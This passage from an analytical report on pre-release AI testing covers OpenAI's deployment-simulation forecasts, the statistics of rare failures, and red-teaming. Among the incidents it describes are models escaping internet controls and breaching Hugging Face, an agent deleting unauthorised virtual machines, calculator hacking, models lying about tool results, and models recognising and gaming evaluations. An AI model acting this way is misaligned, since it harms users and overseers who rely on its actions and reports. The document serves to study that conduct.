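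A harder problem is that the models were right to think the exercise was fake. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it described either the whole environment or the people in it as unreal. The same belief was wrong during the real incident. A harmful action in the simulation could therefore come from a model that would stop if it met real people or one that would find an excuse to continue.

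Anthropic also restarted the real transcript at several points and changed the evidence Mythos 5 saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. This method stays closer to the incident but works less well for comparing models, because a newer model has to continue from Mythos 5's decisions, which it might never have made itself.

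The assessment also describes an earlier choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that rewarded it for respecting limits, for example by accepting that a task was impossible. The other, trained without those tasks, did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. As in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, people preferred the version that turned out to be worse in a way their ratings did not measure.

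### When testing itself causes harm

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a larger incident. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

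Many of the agents were looking for answers to test questions they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The reckless behavior of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 also involved tasks that a model cannot finish by permitted means, so such tasks are obvious candidates for future tests, run on computers with no route to the internet.

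In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI restarted its tests. The breach of Hugging Face followed within days. As with the complaint from India before Bing's preview, the warning did not reach or persuade the people who could have acted on it.

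Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote in an X post quoted by Axios that external release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. Red teaming just before release and a limited preview would both come too late to prevent that.

Anthropic is now trying a longer delay at one of these earlier stages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. That is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic spent reviewing Mythos Preview. But Anthropic discovered that model's most worrying behaviour by watching it do real work, so the delay will reveal similar problems only if people give the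 new model long, realistic tasks in the meantime.

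## OpenAI's deployment simulation: replaying real conversations before release

In June 2026 OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method for testing an unreleased model on realistic tasks. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI can then study how the new model answers real requests before any user receives its answers.

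OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the result as "a deployment-like preview". Like a limited preview, the simulation samples ordinary use instead of searching where someone expects harm. But the people in the old conversations never see the new replies, so they can't complain about them, act on them or come back the next day.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well these replays forecast a model's behaviour after release. The researchers work at OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat their main experiments because the conversations are private.

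### The five steps

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in software set up to resemble ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of known misbehaviours and fix the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise each one. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
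5. After the release, the same grader scores a sample of the new model's real replies. The researchers check whether they missed a kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to look up a museum's opening hours. The researchers cut the conversation off after that request and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. If GPT-5.4's search fails and it invents hours that it says came from the museum's website, the grader flags the reply as "lying about tools", a category for replies that misreport what a tool returned or make up a result.

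GPT-5.2 had done this in 65.0 of every 100,000 replies in real use, and GPT-5.4 did it in 198.2 of every 100,000 in the replay, so the researchers forecast that the behaviour would become about three times as common. After release, the rate was 206.8. At the forecast rate, a sample of 200,000 conversations, roughly the number OpenAI had from GPT-5.2, would contain almost 400 flagged replies, enough that chance would typically shift the forecast by only about 5%.

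### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before answering. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, self-harm and emotional reliance. The other nine were mostly forms of misalignment, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

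The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the new forecasts without knowing the results, but too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to launch GPT-5.4.

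After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the figures they were comparing their method with. Correcting each one made deployment simulation look worse, and the paper reports the corrected results.

OpenAI compared deployment simulation with two alternatives. One was its existing set of "Challenging Prompts", real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

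### Predicting what would get better or worse

Challenging Prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three model upgrades, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. All four models passed every extremism prompt, so the score stayed the same while the real rate changed. Anthropic's original injection tests for Claude in Chrome also couldn't show further changes once every attack in them failed. But extremist replies were so rare, between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000, that some of these changes involve only a handful of replies and could be chance. When smaller changes are also counted, deployment simulation's lead is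 narrower, with 20 correct out of 27 against 16 for Challenging Prompts.

Knowing which behaviours are likely to get much worse still helps with a release decision. Deployment simulation correctly predicted 84% of the large changes across all the categories the researchers tracked, many of which have no equivalent in Challenging Prompts.

### Where the forecasts failed

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off.

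| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
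| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking, in which the model passes off arithmetic as a web search, was 21 times as common as forecast. Based on the replay, the behaviour was expected to nearly disappear, but it tripled. A forecast of no change would have been much closer.

Deployment simulation beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast probability p and K flagged replies out of N, it is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N, and lower is better. Errors about common behaviours affect the score most, so the loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled the large gain from forecasting lies about tools.

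Deployment simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that large changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change. The no-change assumption is also flawed as a safety check because it never predicts that a new model will be worse.

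The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast that ranked them correctly would correlate strongly with the real rates.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce its real rates, apart from chance. The mismatches accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software generating the replies differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. Differences between users' requests before and after the release mattered less.

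By July the simulation had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol answer the same conversations and compared the results, which largely cancels out flaws in the simulation that affect both models equally. From this comparison, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies about mental health.

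OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations through GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but later improvements changed the simulation so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare the resulting forecasts with the outcome. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only model for which the paper tests forecasts made without knowledge of the results. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that scores well in training but isn't what the developer wanted. Users might trust the answer more because the model seems to have looked it up.

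The behaviour was new, so the earlier conversations contained no examples for GPT-5.1 to copy. The model still produced it when the researchers replayed those conversations, and they found that their automated audit would have caught it before the release. They did not have to imagine the failure first, as red teamers and benchmark designers usually must.

Still, Williams and colleagues call this "limited positive evidence", because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. They also ran the audit in hindsight, when OpenAI already knew about the problem. Anyone running it before the release would have had to pick the problem out from other oddities and persuade someone that it mattered.

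Calculator hacking was also the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in these releases, so they had no other case on which to test the audit. They may have missed others, since a behaviour that an automated audit doesn't recognise as a problem could go unnoticed both in the replay and in real use.

OpenAI found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4 and concluded that any it had missed occurred in at most about 3 in 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit catches every new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000.

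A replay before the April 2025 update might have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because praise for someone who has stopped taking medication is plainly a bad reply even without the rest of the conversation. But the auditor or grader would have had to count flattery as a failure, and the 20 categories include replies that reinforce delusions but not sycophancy in general.

### Evaluation awareness

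Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, it will look safer than it is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. It can also grow during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn described a training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model.

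Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. Monitors also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test, and for metagaming, or any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

| Source of transcripts | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
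|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 recognised between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each traditional test as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

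The figures for simulated and real conversations are close, which suggests that the replay added few clues of its own. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, the new model continues from replies that a different model wrote, and a more capable model might notice the change.

Results for GPT-6 Astra are less reassuring. In September, OpenAI reported that when Astra replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Astra may also show evaluation awareness more often in real work, which could explain part of the gap.

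Astra received fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference remained after OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned being tested. But a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down, so this check only partly answers the concern.

Traditional tests had a bigger problem with Astra, which at its highest reasoning setting showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of Apollo Research's samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and a testing period of only three days, low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence about whether the model was aligned.

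### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, and those files have usually changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the researchers are trying to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes a plausible response. Williams and colleagues gave the simulator four kinds of help:

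- the record of the original task, so that an identical command can get the same result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator can run some commands;
- a database of past commands and responses;
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 replayed it. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated ending side by side and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

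The 49.5% figure may somewhat overstate the simulation's realism, because the researchers had adjusted the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. Later win rates were lower, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. A copy of the original record also helps less when the new model takes different steps, so the simulation may be least realistic when it does something unexpected.

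The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless matched what OpenAI saw when it monitored staff using the model. The replay suggested that the model would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the increase OpenAI saw was of similar size. Severe actions are ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

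This resembles the recklessness that Anthropic's staff saw in Mythos Preview, so replay can catch at least some failures of that kind. But part of OpenAI's sample came from employees already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result doesn't show that replaying older work alone would have given the same warning. Anthropic's 24-hour review had also run Mythos Preview on a week of real staff prompts, and it underestimated the problem.

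The Astra replay covered 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe behaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference so large that it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Although Astra received fewer flags overall, it searched for passwords and other credentials more often. OpenAI cautions that its employees' coding work differs from customers' use, so the results mainly concern risks inside the company.

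### WildChat, a public substitute

Outside researchers have no access to recent ChatGPT conversations, but they can use older public ones. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected one million conversations dating from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats anonymously.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders could therefore use WildChat to get a rough picture, but not to settle a close comparison between models.

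Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat conversations as in real use. The newest of those conversations was about 18 months older than the model. An outside group with access to GPT-5.1 could therefore have produced the failure without OpenAI's data, but would still have had to recognise it.

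WildChat works less well for agents. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents than for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all misaligned behaviour, which includes those six categories. Some weakness is still likely, because about two thirds of the conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Such a collection would also be of little use for studying two-hour chats like Kevin Roose's with Bing.

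Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, a comparison no company can make using its competitors' private conversations. For 11 of the models, they compared their ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke dangerous behaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll suggest this is because both methods mostly measure everyday faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. A less cautious explanation would be that ordinary chats reveal a model's tendency towards dangerous behaviour. Their judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's other models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it came from OpenAI too.

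### What replay leaves out

In a replay, the new model writes one reply and the conversation ends, so nobody learns how the user would have reacted. This would be a serious gap in a case like Bing's, where the chatbot's own hostile replies probably made later ones more likely. If Microsoft had replayed users' long chats with a calmer model, the new chatbot would have written each reply as the continuation of a calm conversation.

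In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But they were forecasting average rates, which a few very long conversations hardly affect.

Users' reactions may also help explain why the simulation forecast emotional reliance poorly, because conversations from before GPT-5.4's release could not include people who had grown attached to it. Flaws in the simulation could equally be responsible. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) looks for model failures by examining how users respond, but that evidence exists only once people are using the model.

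A replay also can't include requests that nobody has made yet. Before Anthropic released its Chrome extension, it had few or no records of customers asking Claude to sort their inbox in their own browser, and attackers had no extension to target. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work if what models can do changed suddenly. When a company releases its first product, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, it has no earlier conversations to replay.

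The ChatGPT forecasts didn't cover even existing use fully, because the researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who deliberately misuse ChatGPT probably have more reason than others to choose temporary chats or refuse permission, so the sample may understate such misuse.

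Another limitation is that the same AI grader scores both the replayed and the real replies. If it overlooks a kind of deception in both, the forecast will still look accurate. To identify misaligned behaviour, the grader often relies on the model's written reasoning to show what the model intended. Future models may write down less of their reasoning or learn to disguise it.

Finally, some failures are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a replay of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. It therefore continues to use red teaming and targeted tests for rare but severe harms.

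## How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

The chance that anyone sees a rare failure before release depends partly on how often it occurs and how many conversations people have with the system.

Suppose that in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a chatbot says two medicines are safe to take together when the combination is dangerous. A red team holds 10,000 conversations like those of ordinary users. In a preview, 1,000 users each hold 20 conversations a day for 30 days, for a total of 600,000.

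### The detection formula

If p is the prevalence of the mistake, a single conversation avoids it with probability 1 − p. If conversations are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the odds in another, all n of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the mistake at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of mistakes. That number is 0.1 for the red team and six for the preview. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 10 million conversations a day after general release.

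| Prevalence | Red team (10,000) | Preview (600,000) | First day of general release (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 6% | 63% |

The preview has its greatest advantage in the middle row. Both methods find the common failure, and both will probably miss the rarest one, which would then occur about once a day after release.

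Some real failures are common enough to show up in a small random sample. Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking at 35.2 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 replies has about a 97% chance of including at least one case.

### What a clean result rules out

If the red team never sees the mistake in n independent conversations, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the rate p at which the chance of never seeing the mistake, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. It is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

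The red team's bound is 3 in 10,000, 30 times the true rate. A failure that common would happen 3,000 times in a day of 10 million conversations. A preview with no failures would give a bound of 1 in 200,000. A tester needs 300,000 conversations without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies an exact version of this bound to language models solving school maths problems. For models that made no errors at an evaluation size of one million, the paper gives an upper limit of 5.3 errors per million. The rule of three would give 3 per million, and the higher figure matches a stricter confidence level of 99.5%.

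### Mistakes that nobody reports

The example so far assumes that someone recognises every mistake. But a person who trusts the chatbot's advice about medicines has no reason to complain about it. If preview users notice and report only 1% of the mistakes, the expected number of reports is 0.06, and the chance of getting at least one falls from 99.8% to about 6%.

The red team could then be more likely to catch the mistake, even with one sixtieth of the conversations. If its members include pharmacists who read every reply and recognise the mistake, its chance stays at 9.5%.

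One report may not be enough either. A developer who investigates only after three similar complaints would have about a 1 in 29,000 chance of receiving three. A single complaint also helps only if someone at the company understands it, which apparently didn't happen with the forum post about Sydney.

### Mistakes that depend on the user

Now suppose that the chatbot gives this bad advice only to people who take both medicines, and that 1 person in 2,000 does. For the overall prevalence to stay at 1 in 100,000, the mistake must occur in 2% of their conversations. Anyone like this in the preview would hold 600 conversations and meet the mistake about 12 times, so the question is whether the preview includes such a person. With 1,000 users, the chance is

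1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 39%.

The expected number of mistakes is still six, but most likely there will be either none or about a dozen during the preview. Doubling the length of the preview would hardly change the 39% chance of at least one mistake, while doubling the number of users would raise it to 63%.

The rule of three also changes if a failure depends on the kind of person using the product, because each person then counts as one trial. If 1,000 people use the preview and none of them sees the failure, the upper bound on the share of people affected is 3 in 1,000. In a product with 100 million users, that would be up to 300,000 people.

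Under-reporting makes this worse, and how much worse depends on whether the same users miss the mistake every time. If each mistake independently has a 1% chance of being reported, the preview has about a 5.5% chance of receiving a report, because an affected user has a dozen opportunities to make one. That chance drops to 0.5% if 1% of affected users always recognise the mistake and the rest never do.

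### What good aim is worth

Red teamers can choose what to ask about. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations is about mixing medicines, and the mistake happens only in those. A red team that asks only about mixing medicines will see the mistake 1,000 times as often, in 1% of its conversations. In 10,000 attempts, it can expect to see the mistake about 100 times, as many as in 10 million ordinary conversations.

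The red team would have the same chance of seeing the failure as the preview's 600,000 conversations if targeting the right subject made the failure 60 times as common. That isn't hard for a subject someone has thought of. But targeting can also make a failure less likely to appear. A team that spends nine tenths of its conversations on weapons and hacking has only 1,000 left for everything else, and about a 1% chance of seeing the medicine mistake.

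As with the safety tests of Astra, the 1% failure rate in the aimed test is not the prevalence in ordinary use. To find that, the developer has to multiply the 1% by the share of ordinary conversations about mixing medicines, which has to come from records of real use or from a guess.

For the same reason, the number of faults a red team finds is a poor measure of how much safer it has made the product. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

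Developers can also make failures more common by changing the model instead of the questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal signals to make it less safe, sampling answers from the altered model, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have only a 5% chance of producing such a failure.

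Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the outputs of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. They measure how often the mixtures comply, then extrapolate the trend to the original model. The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing to identify which harmful requests the original would occasionally obey. But it requires a less safe version of the model, and the trend may not hold elsewhere. Both methods mainly estimate how a model answers a given request, so a developer still has to find out how often users make that request.

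### Good–Turing: estimating the unseen from what appeared once

The rule of three applies to a failure that the tester can name. A developer also needs to know how often to expect types of failure that nobody has seen yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Their estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

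Suppose the preview's staff log 200 failures and sort them into 40 types, 12 of which occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate is 12/200, so the next failure they log has about a 6% chance of being a new type. Over the preview's 600,000 conversations, that works out to about one failure of a new type per 50,000 conversations, or about 200 on the first day of general release if users have 10 million conversations that day.

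If a type makes up a share q of all failures, the chance that it appears exactly once among n logged failures is nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives the type's average contribution to the estimate, q(1 − q)^(n−1). The chance that the type is absent from the log and then turns up next is q(1 − q)^n, which is always slightly smaller but almost the same for a rare type. Adding these up over all types shows that the estimate is close to the true chance of a new type and, on average, slightly too high.

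*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of random inputs to another program to try to make it crash. In one example, a fuzzer tested a library that reads image files, and each type was a different path through the library's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of finding a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had taken 95 paths exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the library. A crash would have counted as a new type, so the estimated chance that the next input would cause one was at most 0.8 in a million.

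A fuzzer's inputs are a poor guide to how people use software. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) therefore apply the estimate to reports from beta testers, so that it describes users. By the same logic, a Good–Turing estimate from a red team's log predicts the red team's chance of finding a new failure, not the public's.

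They call the estimate an upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

An estimate from a small log is also very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, however common or rare the types are, the error for n logged failures is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln 80/n) with 95% confidence. For 200 logged failures that is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee alone can't rule out a true value of 42% where the estimate was 6%. The error will usually be much smaller, but a developer would need about 20,000 logged failures to guarantee that it is below four points.

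The estimate also depends on how staff keep the log. If they merge duplicate reports, every type appears once and the estimate becomes 40/40, or 100%. If they file all bad medical advice under one heading, a new dangerous combination won't count as new. The estimate also leaves out any type of failure that no user recognises, because it never enters the log.

### Extrapolating from the worst test results

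The other approach, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, uses near misses. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe answer today may still have a 1% chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the question's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by asking the question many times, or sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

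Jones and colleagues take the ten test questions with the highest elicitation probabilities, convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a question is. For many behaviours the points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the elicitation probabilities for questions too rare to appear in the test. On this line, each tenfold increase in rarity divides −ln p by the same number.

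Suppose the pharmacists write 1,000 questions about mixing medicines and get these results, which are also invented.

| How rare the question is | −ln p | Chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

A model might well answer all 1,000 questions safely if asked each one once. But the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 such questions will probably get a dangerous answer more than a third of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down.

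The forecasts also give the chance of at least one failure across many different questions. The detection formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), with a separate failure probability for each question. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single question is likely to cause a failure.

The test of the method used 100,000 AI-written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 requests to 90,000. Overall, they were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

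Some misses were much larger, which raised the average error to 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues never forecast for deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test, and they drew the test and "deployment" requests from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real messages marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, by a factor of between 5 and 246 at the deployment size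 where each model did worst.

Those figures come from a harsh test of the method, with only 44 messages in each test set, whereas Jones and colleagues used at least 100. On a closely related score for one of the models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test messages and too high with 25,000. The method can therefore err in either direction, and a developer can't assume that its errors will be on the safe side.

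Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The points may follow a curve that bends upwards beyond the tested range, or the test may lack a rare kind of input much more dangerous than the rest. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts misses all of them about 87% of the time, and the line is then fitted only to the milder prompts. The method can extrapolate from a small sample, but the sample must be large enough to include the rare, dangerous kinds of input.

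### When conversations are not independent

All these calculations assume that each conversation is an independent draw from a fixed population. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials, because the responses may share users, earlier messages or retrieved documents.

Even a weak correlation between conversations by the same person matters when each user contributes hundreds of them. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is that correlation. In the version of the example where only people taking both medicines are at risk, ρ is 0.02. With 600 conversations per user, the preview's 600,000 conversations are equivalent to about 46,000 independent ones.

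The preview's users may also differ from the public. If its volunteers are younger and healthier, perhaps only 1 in 20,000 takes both medicines, and the chance that the preview includes such a person falls from 39% to about 5%. A larger preview with the same kind of volunteers would be more likely to include one, but it would still tend to underestimate the failure rate among the public.

The system also changes during a preview. If the developer updates the chatbot two days before the preview ends and the update introduces the medicine mistake, only the last 40,000 conversations can reveal it. Even if every user is equally at risk and reports every mistake, the chance of seeing it drops from 99.8% to 33%.

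Deliberate misuse fits the formula worst, because people learn from one another. A request that makes the chatbot misbehave may be rare during the preview only because few people have thought of it. Once someone posts the wording online, how often it is used depends on how many people copy it, which can't be predicted by counting earlier conversations.

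## Which failures each method finds, and why

In the six cases, the first people to see the failure were not always users in a limited preview.

| Failure | What testing had covered | Who saw it first | Why testing missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse nobody had prioritised (GPT-3) | Research on likely misuse, mainly disinformation | OpenAI staff watching customers' use | OpenAI expected other kinds of misuse |
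| Hostility in long conversations (Bing Chat) | 12 areas of risk for GPT-4, then many rounds on the chatbot | Probably a user of Microsoft's trial in India, then preview users | Nobody tested long personal chats, and a complaint had no effect |
| Flattery that users liked (GPT-4o) | Skills, misuse and user ratings | OpenAI's own staff, before launch | No launch test measured it, and good ratings outweighed staff's doubts |
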